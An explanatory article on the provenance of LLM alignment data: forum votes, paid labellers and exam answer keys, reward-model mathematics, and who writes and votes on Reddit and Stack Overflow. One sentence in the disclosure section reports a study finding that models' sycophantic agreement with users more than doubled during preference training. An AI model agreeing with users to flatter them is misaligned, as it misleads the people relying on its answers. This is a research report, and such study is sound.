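# Whose preferences are encoded when alignment data comes from exam questions and web forums

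## How do people's values get into a preference dataset?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then shape its behaviour with a much smaller amount of material called alignment data, which consists of example answers for it to imitate and pairs of answers with the better one marked. Developers pay people to write some of this data, but they also take questions, answers and ratings from web forums such as Reddit, Stack Exchange and Zhihu (a Chinese question-and-answer site), and from exams such as China's college entrance test. Most of the forum users and examiners were not trying to teach a machine how to behave, and nobody chose them to represent everyone else. Their judgements can still affect how a model answers people in every country where it is sold.

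One of those judgements comes from AskCulinary, a Reddit forum for cooking questions, where a user was tired of using tweezers to take apart about ten pounds of raspberries, down to the individual seeds. One reply suggested Pectinex, an enzyme that cooks use to separate citrus segments. Another explained that raspberry juice leaves a bright stain that fades within weeks. The enzyme comment scored 340 and the stain comment 166. Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky included the question, the two comments and the outcome in Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a collection of about 385,000 such comparisons.

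In this example, the question is the prompt, the two comments are the answers, and the label is the judgement that the enzyme comment is better. A preference dataset is a large collection of such records. The label here comes from a vote count, but in other datasets it comes from a paid annotator, an exam's official answer key, or a model judge (a language model that ranks answers in place of people). Provenance means where each part of a record came from, who made it and how it was filtered. For SHP, that includes the choice of 18 forums with at least 100,000 subscribers each, and the rules that removed edited posts and comments by moderators. The label doesn't show any of this history because it is a single 0 or 1.

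### From pairs to a trained model

Values can enter at more than one stage of training. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pretraining corpora, used for the initial text prediction, from instruction fine-tuning datasets and preference datasets.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler of the two later stages. The developer supplies a prompt x and one good answer y, and training raises the probability π(y | x) that the model gives to that answer, without comparing it to any other. If y is a popular forum reply, the model imitates its tone, its length and whatever the writer took for granted, as well as its advice.

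Preference optimisation uses the pairs. Often the developer first trains a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score r(x, y). The link between scores and labels is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The predicted chance that a judge picks the first answer depends only on how far its score exceeds the second answer's score. Equal scores give a chance of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The lead is also the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of picking the first answer divided by the chance of picking the second. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the labels as well as possible. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists what the single score has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and taste,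 along with the annotator's culture and the interface used for the comparison.

The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying from the model it started as. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work from the ideal solution to this problem, which has the form

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

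π_ref is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. The finished model therefore reflects both the starting model's tendencies and the preferences in the labels.

### Who asks, who answers, who judges

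Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, split the making of a preference dataset into three steps. With p for the prompt, r_A and r_B for the two answers (not scores, in this formula) and y for the label, every record comes from

Pr(p) · Pr(r_A, r_B | p) · Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

People's values enter a preference dataset through three distributions. The prompt distribution is which questions appear and how often. The answer distribution is which pairs of answers appear for a given question. The label distribution is how often each answer is preferred. Different people or machines can produce each one.

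| Dataset | Who asks | Who answers | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Reddit users | Reddit users | Reddit voters, collectively |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Annotators in live chats | A language model | Individual annotators |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants, many of them asking about values | 21 language models | The same participants |
| Community Alignment (Meta) | Annotators, plus researchers who set some prompts in advance | One language model, told to vary its answers | 3,603 annotators in five countries |

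An exam question fits the same scheme. If an examining body writes the question, the options and the answer key, it appears in all three columns.

The choice of questions in a preference dataset deserves as much attention as the preference labels, which tend to be the focus of debate about whose values a model carries. In SHP, the cooking and baking forums together supply 98,014 pairs, a quarter of the total, while the forum for social science questions supplies 3,041. These proportions result from which forums the compilers picked, how busy those forums are and how many comments each post attracts, rather than from a decision by voters.

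### What a label can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A preference is measurable if the paired answers differ in a way that a label could express a preference about, and expressed if that difference predicts which answer wins. In their example, one answer to whether a hot dog is a sandwich has emojis and the other has none, so the pair can be used to measure a preference for emojis. If answers with emojis win more often across the dataset, the judges have expressed that preference. If both answers in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the labels can't show which kind the judges would have preferred.

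Movva and colleagues looked for such differences without guessing at them beforehand. They converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a small network to describe the result with 32 features, about four of which are active in any one pair. They then used a regression that controlled for length to find which features were associated with winning. On average, the features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance, so they miss a good part of what influences judges. A feature can also predict the label without being the reason for anyone's choice, although a model trained on the data will learn it either way.

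The Bradley-Terry formula predicts which of two answers is preferred from the difference between their scores, so anything that adds equally to both scores cancels. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by multiplying its clarity by one weight and how strongly it urges duty to parents by another, then adding the results. If both answers urge that duty equally, the duty term cancels. Any value of the duty weight, positive or negative, then fits the label equally well, so the label provides no signal for adjusting it.

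The choice of prompts affects which values a dataset records, even when the judges stay the same. Suppose everyone on one panel of judges thinks a son should give up a job abroad to look after his father, and everyone on another thinks he should please himself. The two panels could still label a cooking dataset identically, because the answers they compare don't differ on that question. Their disagreement can show up in the labels only if a prompt draws out answers on both sides. Otherwise the labels contain no information about the question, and the model more or less keeps the view it had before training on them.

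The best experimental support comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). In one example, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but if the model only writes secular replies, annotators cannot choose between the two. Across everyday prompts, four ordinary samples from a model included at least one answer expressing traditional values just 15% of the time, averaged over models.

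Zhang and colleagues then took the prompts from PRISM and had a single model judge label pairs of answers according to one chosen value at a time, such as traditional or secular values. When the answers came from ordinary sampling, whether from one model or from 21, fine-tuned models beat the originals at matching the chosen value only about as often as chance would predict. The rate rose to around 70–90% when one model had to write four answers representing diverse values. The judge agreed with hand labels only 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other, but the judge and the prompts were the same in every condition, so the judge's errors can't easily explain a gap that wide.

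This experiment varied the answers but not the prompts. Extending its result to prompts is an inference, though a small one, because answers to a question that never raises a value show the same lack of contrast on that value as answers from a model that always takes one side.

### What the model had already

Developers build a reward model from a language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that some of the original model's leanings survive. They trained reward models from Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google) on identical preference data with identical settings, then scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma versions favoured words about love and relationships. The gap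 narrowed early in training and then stopped. Roughly 100,000 preference pairs were enough to offset most of the gap between those two families, but not between either of them and Qwen, a family from Alibaba. So on a subject that the labels leave open, the reward model may still push the language model it trains in a direction that comes from pretraining.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. They left out all questions about work and family, but the models shifted toward the trained side on those topics about as strongly as on the topics they had seen. So a dataset with no prompts about parents could still change what a model says about them, if it contained enough pairs that set personal choice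 against the group in other settings. The experiment's training data was deliberately one-sided. Ordinary forum data is much more mixed, so it probably has a weaker effect on topics it doesn't cover.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through training and tested them on 550 value-laden questions. Most of the shift in the models' values came from supervised fine-tuning. On immigration, one Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, reaching that level within the first tenth of the training run. Preference optimisation on two standard datasets then changed little, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to a small "value gap", meaning that the winning and losing answers mostly took the same stance and differed in style. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13 on one of those datasets, but the change was larger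 on climate change, where one algorithm raised the supportive share by 0.27.

When Bhatia and colleagues deliberately wrote pairs of responses with opposite stances, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53, while PPO, another common algorithm, barely changed it. A measurable difference in stance within the pairs is therefore necessary for the labels to have a direct effect, but it doesn't guarantee one.

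In 2026, Google DeepMind reported a related result: versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash trained only with pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished products on safety tests. The team does not extend the finding to other model families, and safety tests don't measure cultural values. Still, both results suggest that a forum reply may pass on more of its author's outlook when a model is trained to imitate it than when it serves as the higher-voted reply in a preference pair.

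### When communities disagree

Suppose two communities compare joking answers with plain ones and disagree about which are better. Community A supplies 70% of the labeled pairs and prefers jokes, with log-odds of +1 for choosing the joking answer. Community B supplies the other 30% and dislikes jokes just as much, with log-odds of −1.

Members of A pick the joke with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and members of B with probability σ(−1) = 0.269. In the pooled data the joke wins at a rate of

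0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269 ≈ 0.59

A single reward model that cannot distinguish the two communities fits this rate with log-odds of ln(0.592 / 0.408) ≈ +0.37. The model's preference for jokes is weaker than A's and opposite to B's, so it matches nobody in either community.

Stronger preferences among B's members would not change the result. If they never chose a joke, the pooled rate would still be 0.7 × 0.731 ≈ 0.51, just over half, because each pair counts once however much the judge cares. The 70% is a share of pairs, not of people, so a small community that produces many pairs can outweigh a large one that produces few, unless the developer reweights the data.

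The next stage of training can turn this mild lean into a near-certainty. By the formula for the ideal tuned model, if the starting model was equally likely to joke or not and β is 0.1, the odds of a joke become e^(0.37/0.1), or about 42 to 1, so the model jokes roughly 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and calculate that at 0.1 an 80% majority becomes 99.9999% of the output. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no penalty, a 51% to 49% split is enough for the majority's answer to become the only output.

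These figures assume that training reaches its optimum, which it often doesn't, so they are more reliable for the direction of the error than for its size. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, PPO hardly changed the model even when all the preference pairs agreed.

The example also assumes that the prompt doesn't reveal which community it came from. A reward model scores an answer given its prompt, so if B's questions are in another language, or in the recognisable style of one forum, the model can learn that jokes score well in one setting and badly in the other. Movva and colleagues found that the same feature can be preferred in one widely used dataset and dispreferred in another, and developers commonly mix such datasets. If the prompts differ enough, the reward model may learn both preferences. But a member of B who asks a question in the same words as a member of A will still be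 given a joke.

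## What do developers take from forums and exams?

How much of a forum's judgement reaches a model depends on which parts of the forum the developer copies. A developer could copy only the question from the AskCulinary thread about raspberry seeds, have a model write new answers and pay somebody to compare them. The forum's users then influence what the model is asked about, but not which replies count as good. The developer could instead train the model to imitate the comment about Pectinex, or copy both comments with their scores and use the votes as the label, as in SHP.

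Unlike forums, exams come with an answer key, which the examining body alone decides. Where the answer is a number or a letter, a program can check millions of responses against the key at almost no cost.

Developers have used all four. WorldPM, a collection from Alibaba's Qwen team that is far larger than SHP, also uses forum votes as labels. Three Chinese collections with similar names take different things. COIG includes exam questions with their answers, COIG-CQIA takes human answers from sites such as Zhihu, and COIG-P takes questions and uses language models to answer them and rank the answers.

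### Votes as practice material

To reduce the need for expensive human labels, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, added a training stage for reward models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. After ordinary pretraining, the model learned from millions of comparisons built from public websites, then from a small set of purpose-made labels.

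For Stack Exchange, they gave every answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest integer, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with negative votes scored −1. Each pair consisted of two answers to the same question with different scores, and the higher-scoring answer was labelled better. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 4, while an unaccepted one with 10 upvotes scores 3, so the asker's choice can outweigh a small difference in upvotes. Unaccepted answers with 8 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they can't form a pair.

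Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million training pairs, about 70% of the combined data. Reddit supplied another 1.1 million, each made of two comment threads that differ only in the last comment, with the more upvoted one labelled better. Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million from edits that reverted suspected vandalism, with the restored text labelled better.

The Reddit pairs came from about 50 forums that Askell and colleagues believed had the best data, from r/philosophy to r/SkincareAddiction. The votes on r/AmItheAsshole, where users judge who behaved badly in a dispute, are the most plainly moral verdicts, but the researchers left that forum out because it overlapped with one of their test sets.

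The practice stage helped most when purpose-made labels were scarce. With 500 labelled pairs, it clearly improved the average accuracy of models above roughly a billion parameters across tests that included choosing between summaries and judging everyday morality. Smaller models didn't appear to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the larger models still improved, but by less.

It is less clear whether the voters' rankings explain the improvement. Askell and colleagues got better results when they discarded part of the ranking. They taught the model separately that answer A is good and answer B is bad, rather than that A beats B. On average this raised later accuracy by 5 points with 500 labelled pairs and by 2 points with 5,000. Their explanation is that a detailed ranking learned from a forum may conflict with the later labels, and the model then has to unlearn it. A toy experiment with 676 symbols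 in an arbitrary order supports this. Training first on a slightly scrambled order helped the model learn the true one, but training first on a badly scrambled order was worse than skipping that step.

Two other results support this. Training on the comparisons alone usually gave worse results than skipping the practice stage, and it became useful only when the model also learned to imitate the better text in each pair. When Askell and colleagues replaced the losing Reddit comment with one written by a language model, the practice transferred better to two of the tests, with mixed results on the ethics tests. They suspect the improvement occurred because those two tests also contain machine-written text. Even so, a good part of the benefit may come from exposure to popular forum writing, regardless of how voters ranked it. These experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether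 a forum's particular values survive the later training.

### Forum questions with paid judges

For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues started with about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They kept posts from forums they thought the general population could understand, dropped posts on topics such as graphic sex or suicide, and filtered the summaries by length, which left 123,169 posts.

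Stiennon and colleagues took 54% of their Reddit posts from a single forum, r/relationships. AskReddit supplied 13%, r/relationship_advice 7%, r/tifu (stories about the writer's own blunders) 7% and r/dating_advice 2%. Cooking supplied 0.1%. They acknowledge that about two thirds of the data concerns relationships, which they call "a fairly specific domain".

OpenAI hired people to compare summaries instead of using the votes on these posts as labels. It recruited them through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and they made 64,832 comparisons. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, with one respondent each from South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India. Most had a university degree.

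These labellers were expected to apply the researchers' standard, since the stated goal was summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". OpenAI trained the labellers on examples with known answers, kept those who agreed often enough, and fired the weakest performers as the project went on. On one subset, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. So the labels mostly reflect a small research team's idea of a good summary, applied by people in several countries.

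Labellers judged whether summaries of Reddit posts were faithful, clear and short. A labeller reading about a failing marriage had to decide which summary described it better, and was not asked whether the couple should separate. The comparisons therefore probably contain little about how people think relationships should work. They do record a taste in summaries that differs from the forum's own practice, since the labellers preferred the larger trained model's summaries to those the Reddit users had written about their own posts.

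A year later OpenAI built a model that searches the web before answering. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers, 98% of them to questions from r/explainlikeimfive, a forum for simple explanations of complicated things. The model wrote both answers in each pair, and contractors chose between them. In total, 56 people compared answers or demonstrated good searches, and the five most active supplied about half of the data. Nakano and colleagues describe the contractors as highly educated, usually with at least an undergraduate degree.

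The contractors' instructions put unsupported claims first among the things to look for, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question. OpenAI took questions from the forum but kept the forum's answers out as far as it could, removing Reddit and Quora pages from the model's search results so that the model couldn't copy answers from them.

New contractors, given much shorter instructions, chose the best model's answers over the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The contractors never saw the answers that lost the vote, so this result doesn't show that Reddit voters had poor judgement. The two groups may also have wanted different things. Nakano and colleagues point out that people on r/explainlikeimfive want original, simplified explanations, but OpenAI didn't want its judges to use originality or simplicity as criteria.

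WebGPT also contains 161 comparisons on school-level multiple-choice science questions. Contractors again chose between whole answers, so OpenAI used the exam questions but did not use their answer keys as labels.

### An audit of the values in three datasets

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to find out whose values a dataset contains when the questions come from one group and the judgements from another. They sorted the contents of WebGPT, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Alpaca GPT-4-LLM (52,002 instructions with model-written answers) into seven kinds of value. They built the categories from articles on human value, mostly in philosophy journals. Five researchers, with nationalities including Indian, American, Nigerian and Pakistani, then labelled 6,501 examples by hand, all from HH-RLHF.

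Information seeking (requests for something of immediate practical use) made up 37% of these, and wisdom and knowledge (a wish for deeper understanding) made up 31%. The rest were duty and accountability (10%), civility and tolerance (8%), empathy and helpfulness (6%), well-being and peace (6%), and justice and rights (3%).

Obi and colleagues used the hand labels to train a classifier, which they ran on all three datasets. It produced these shares for three of the categories:

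| Value | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

For WebGPT, 0.04% is about eight of 19,578 examples. The high share for knowledge is to be expected from a forum where people ask for explanations.

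In a manual check of 500 results, the classifier got 16% wrong and did worst on empathy and well-being. It also learned only from HH-RLHF conversations, which look quite different from WebGPT's long answers with references.

A more serious limit is that the audit barely measures preferences. For WebGPT, Obi and colleagues classified each question together with the first of its two answers, whether or not the contractors had preferred that answer. They trained the classifier on texts of at most 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so the question strongly affects the result. In HH-RLHF, where they classified both answers, each category's share is almost the same among chosen and rejected answers. In the terms of Movva and colleagues, the audit describes the prompts and some of what is measurable in the answers, and finds almost no expressed preference between its categories.

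It would also miss many differences that matter. If a curious user asked why some countries have the death penalty, answers for and against it would probably both count as knowledge. Calling justice "underrepresented" requires a standard for how often it should come up, and the audit doesn't give one. The audit does show that very few of these examples are about justice or rights, so a model has little chance to learn about either from the labels.

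### Exam keys as rewards

Since 2025, published training recipes have heavily used exam and competition questions in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the official one, and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. This method needs no human judge or reward model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists about 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and engineering. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, collected over a million problems, mostly in mathematics, for a model that also reads images. The problems came from open sources and the company's internal collections of school material. *2 OLMo 2 Furious*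 (2025), a report from the United States, describes training on the school-level word problems in GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH.

Research in 2026 still uses exam and contest problems. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 problems from past olympiads and contests. One experiment in *Beyond Variance* (2026) uses only two training problems, one of them from AIME 2025, an American mathematics exam, so the model attempts the same questions many times.

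Developers edit and filter the questions before using them. ByteDance removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that the model couldn't guess. It had an earlier version of the model try each difficult question 16 times, and discarded questions that the model never got right or got right more than 12 times. ByteDance also dropped questions whose official answer was a complex phrase, because the checking program couldn't reliably match such answers.

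An exam essay on a question of values, such as what children owe their parents, has no short answer to match, so under this last rule it can't enter this kind of training unless the developer brings in another judge. A multiple-choice question on law or political theory could, since its answer is a letter, but the multiple-choice questions DeepSeek reports are scientific. On the published evidence, the exam material in reinforcement learning is overwhelmingly mathematics and science, where examiners in different countries would mostly accept the same answers.

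Such training also seems to do little to improve how a model handles open-ended requests. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares models trained with an answer checker and models trained with a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model judge compares open-ended answers, models trained with the checker scored 30 when the training prompts were mathematics problems and 35 when they were questions from many subjects. A model trained on 46 times as many of these mixed-subject questions scored 30. Models trained with a reward model scored 34 with mathematics prompts and 61 when all the prompts came from chats. The test measures how highly the judge rates the answers, which is very different from measuring cultural values, but the results suggest that something other than the answer key determines most of a model's manner.

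DeepSeek deliberately chose some of what its model learned besides correct answers. The company had its model answer large numbers of reasoning questions, kept only the answers that were correct according to the key, and used about 600,000 of them for supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek also wanted the reasoning to sound natural to users, so human annotators rewrote early examples in a conversational style, and a language model then copied that style at scale. As a result, *DeepSeek-R1* tends to reason as "I", while an earlier version trained without these examples more often wrote "we" or avoided the first person. For general requests, DeepSeek used two reward models, trained on model-written answers ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness.

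The main datasets compare as follows:

| Dataset | What developers took | Who or what decides which answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's practice pairs | Questions, answers and votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit; Wikipedia edits | Voters, askers and Wikipedia editors |
| SHP | Reddit questions, comments and votes | Reddit voters |
| WorldPM | Forum questions, answers and votes | Forum voters |
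| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | Posts and their writers' own summaries | Paid labellers |
| WebGPT | Questions, nearly all from r/explainlikeimfive | Paid contractors |
| COIG-CQIA | Questions and human answers from Chinese websites | Nobody compares answers; the model imitates them |
| COIG-P | Questions in Chinese | Language models |
| COIG, exam part | Exam questions and answers | Examining bodies |
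| DeepScaleR | Contest problems and final answers | The answer key, applied by a program |
| DeepSeek-R1, exam questions | Questions and final answers | The answer key, applied by a program |
| Seed1.5-VL, school problems | Problems and final answers | The answer key, applied by a program |

Forum users decide which answer is better in only three of these eleven datasets. In the other eight, they influence the data through the questions they ask or the answers they write.

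### What developers disclose

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes its models' training data, has given the fullest recent account of prompt sources. Its paper *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the size of every prompt set used in supervised fine-tuning. Of the 2.25 million examples for its larger reasoning model, a third are mathematics problems from the OpenThoughts 3 collection, with many problems repeated. About 76,000, or 3%, come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. The list includes no dataset of forum votes.

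Even here, provenance is hard to follow. Most of the entries are earlier datasets with their own sources, so a reader has to go back through those datasets to find which forum or exam a question came from. Filtering also changes the data. The Olmo team removed, among other examples, those with too many Chinese characters or with "Chinese political values reflected in reasoning chains". Much of the reasoning came from Chinese models, and the developers evidently thought that some of those models' values might come with it. Developers rarely state a filter on political values so openly.

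Disclosure at this level lets outsiders test the effect of each part of the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, apart from the reinforcement learning, to study a different question. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a tendency to agree with users to the preference stage, where the rate more than doubled. The tendency was stronger after training on pairs that ranked a large model's answer above a small model's than after training on pairs judged by GPT.

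DeepSeek and ByteDance disclose less. They give totals and general descriptions, such as "publicly available textbooks and online repositories" or internal school collections, but don't name the exams or their countries, though DeepSeek says its mathematics data is mainly in Chinese and English.

The companies behind closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no comparable list. In 2024, Reddit and Stack Overflow, the largest site in the Stack Exchange network, each announced agreements giving Google and OpenAI access to their data. But these agreements don't establish how the companies use the posts. A company could put them into pretraining, let the model look them up when answering, take questions from them for alignment data, or turn the votes into labels. These uses would carry the users' values into the model in very different ways.

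Nobody outside these companies can say what share of a current closed model's prompts comes from forums, whether any of its labels are votes, or which countries' exams it was trained on. The papers by Stiennon, Nakano and Askell show what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2020 and 2021, but either company may have changed its methods since. Testing the finished model doesn't settle the matter either, because if Claude answers a question much as a popular Stack Exchange user would, it might have learned to do so from votes, from imitating answers, or from reading the site during pretraining.

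## Who writes and votes on the forums?

For a forum post to end up in alignment data, its writer has to be online, join the platform and decide to post, and the post then has to pass moderation and meet the rules of whoever compiles the dataset. Some kinds of people drop out more than others at each of these four steps. This creates a selection effect, a gap between a population and the people whose words or votes a dataset contains. Voters go through the same steps, except that they decide to vote rather than post, and the last step applies to the post they voted on.

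SHP's labels come from votes on Reddit, and the labels for most of Anthropic's practice pairs come from votes on Stack Exchange. So who belongs to Reddit and to Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's site for programmers, matters a great deal for such datasets.

### Getting online and joining

In *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, a Pew Research Center report, Gottfried and Park (2025) found that 26% of American adults say they ever use Reddit, up from 18% in 2021. The 2025 figure is weighted and comes from 5,022 adults surveyed between February and June. The survey firm SSRS mailed invitations to randomly chosen addresses and let people answer online, on paper or by phone, so adults who are rarely or never online could take part. Pew surveyed by phone alone in 2021, so part of the rise may come from the change of method.

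About 40% of American college graduates use Reddit, compared with 28% of adults with some college education and 15% of those with a high school education or less. Graduates are a bit over a third of American adults, which implies that they make up roughly half of Reddit's American users. Men, adults under 30 and people who lean Democratic are also more likely to use the site.

"Ever use" covers both someone who opens one thread a year from a search result and someone who posts every day. In a separate survey of 5,123 adults, Pew asked how often people visit Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, but not Reddit.

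Most of Reddit's daily users are outside the United States. According to BestMediaInfo's *Reddit Q3 ad revenue rises 74% to $549 million*, the site had 116 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, of whom 51.6 million (44%) were American. A year earlier, the American share was about 50%. It fell because the number of users abroad grew by 31% and the number in the United States by only 7%.

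The people who write on Reddit may not be changing as quickly as its readers. Reddit's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) describes machine translation, now available in 30 languages, as a major driver of growth outside the United States. Somebody in Brazil who reads a translated American thread counts as an international user without writing anything. SHP and Anthropic's practice pairs also predate this growth, so their writers and voters were probably more American than today's readers.

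The main evidence for Stack Overflow is the company's annual developer survey. Stack Overflow (2022) reported respondents' gender, age and education, and Stack Overflow (2025) has more recent figures on where they live.

| Stack Overflow respondents | Share | Date | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 91.9% | May 2022 | 70,853 |
| Women | 5.2% | May 2022 | 70,853 |
| Under 35 | 68.5% | May 2022 | 70,946 |
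| 45 or older | 11.0% | May 2022 | 70,946 |
| Some kind of degree | 70.0% | May 2022 | 73,268 |
| Living in the United States | 20.4% | May–June 2025 | 49,009 in the whole survey |
| Living in Germany | 8.6% | May–June 2025 | 49,009 in the whole survey |
| Living in India | 7.2% | May–June 2025 | 49,009 in the whole survey |

The gender figures are now more than four years old. The lower rows of the country list are as striking as the top ones. In 2022, Austria had more respondents (833) than China (632).

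Unlike Pew's sample, these respondents selected themselves. Stack Overflow (2025) recruited most of them through notices on its site, blog posts, emails, banner advertisements and social media, and acknowledges that highly engaged users were more likely to notice these invitations. Stack Overflow also warned in *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) that its survey software blocks Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea, and that some people in China might have trouble opening the survey too. If Chinese developers had the same trouble in 2022, it partly explains their small share of respondents, and they may be more common on the site than in the survey.

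None of these figures applies to Quora, Zhihu or Baidu Tieba, a Chinese network of discussion boards. A dataset of Chinese forum answers, such as COIG-CQIA, involves the same four steps but starts with a different population.

### Posting and voting

Most people who read a forum rarely or never contribute to it. In a survey by Stack Overflow (2025), 82% of respondents visited the site at least a few times a month, but only 10% took part that often by asking, answering, commenting or voting. Of the 32,183 people who answered the question about taking part, 31% had never done so and another 38% did so less than once a year. Since the survey mostly reached engaged users, the true share of visitors who don't take part is probably higher.

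Regular participation is also shrinking. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 8% of respondents took part at least a few times a week, and a year later 4% did. AI may be part of the reason. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 70% of respondents asked an AI for answers, and 64% said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions. A dataset of the site's newest questions would therefore probably contain harder questions, from fewer people, than the data Anthropic collected in 2021.

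A few forum contributors write far more than the rest. *Paradise Unplugged*, a 2016 paper by Ford, Smith and colleagues, cites an estimate that 5% of Stack Overflow's users answer 60% of its questions.

*Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) identified 929,000 accounts that had posted at least one toxic comment. They made up 3.1% of the accounts that comment, but wrote 559 million comments, a third of the total. They averaged about 600 comments each, compared with roughly 39 for the other accounts. Very few of their comments were toxic, so this is mainly a finding about volume. The study grouped accounts by toxicity, not activity, so the busiest 3.1% must have written at least a third of all comments, and probably more.

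News sites have a similar pattern. In the comment sections that *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) examines, most commenters post only once or twice. The measured inequality is a lower bound, because the data leaves out readers who never comment.

One user who writes 600 answers can have as much influence on a dataset's answer distribution as 15 users who write 40 each. An outsider can't easily make the same comparison for voters because neither Reddit nor Stack Overflow publishes who cast which vote.

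Unequal posting also changes which groups a dataset contains. Suppose women are 33% of a forum's users and post half as often as men. If each woman writes one post and each man two, then for every 100 users the 33 women write 33 posts and the 67 men write 134. Women's share of the posts is

33 / (33 + 134) ≈ 20%

before any vote or filter. If a compiler then pairs up answers at random, both answers come from men in 64% of the pairs and both come from women in only 4%.

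Ford and colleagues report that women made up about 20% of Stack Overflow's visitors but only 5.8% of its active contributors. These figures imply that female visitors were about a quarter as likely as male visitors to be active contributors. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different sources, and Stack Overflow said its internal statistics pointed to a somewhat smaller imbalance.

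To find out why, Ford and colleagues interviewed 22 women, who ranged from non-contributors to one of the site's top 100 users. They listed 14 barriers and asked 134 women and 1,336 men how much each one had stopped them from contributing. Women rated five barriers significantly higher than men did, including doubts about their own expertise, feeling overwhelmed by the number of competitors and not knowing the site's features. These are people's own explanations, from a survey the researchers circulated by email and in online groups, so they suggest what caused the gap but don't establish it.

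May, Wachs and Hannak (2018), in *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow*, compared men and women who were already active on the site. They started with all 565,171 users who had at least 100 reputation points, which the site awards mainly for upvoted posts, and inferred gender from names and locations. When they checked 100 of the accounts that their first tool had classified as female, they agreed with only 44, so they kept only users whom a second, stricter tool classified the same way. This left 10,571 likely women, whom they compared with an equal number of likely men. In a manual check, they agreed with the classification for 84% of the women and 96% of the men.

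Women asked more questions, while men wrote more answers and cast more votes. So in a dataset that includes everything from the forum, women would have more influence on the prompts than on the answers or labels.

The average woman had about half the reputation of the average man. The scoring rules accounted for part of this, because an upvoted answer earned 10 points and an upvoted question only 5. Men also earned more per answer, even after May and colleagues controlled for factors such as length of membership, while women earned more per question. Differences in what men and women did on the site, and in how many points they earned for it, explained all but 11% of the gap.

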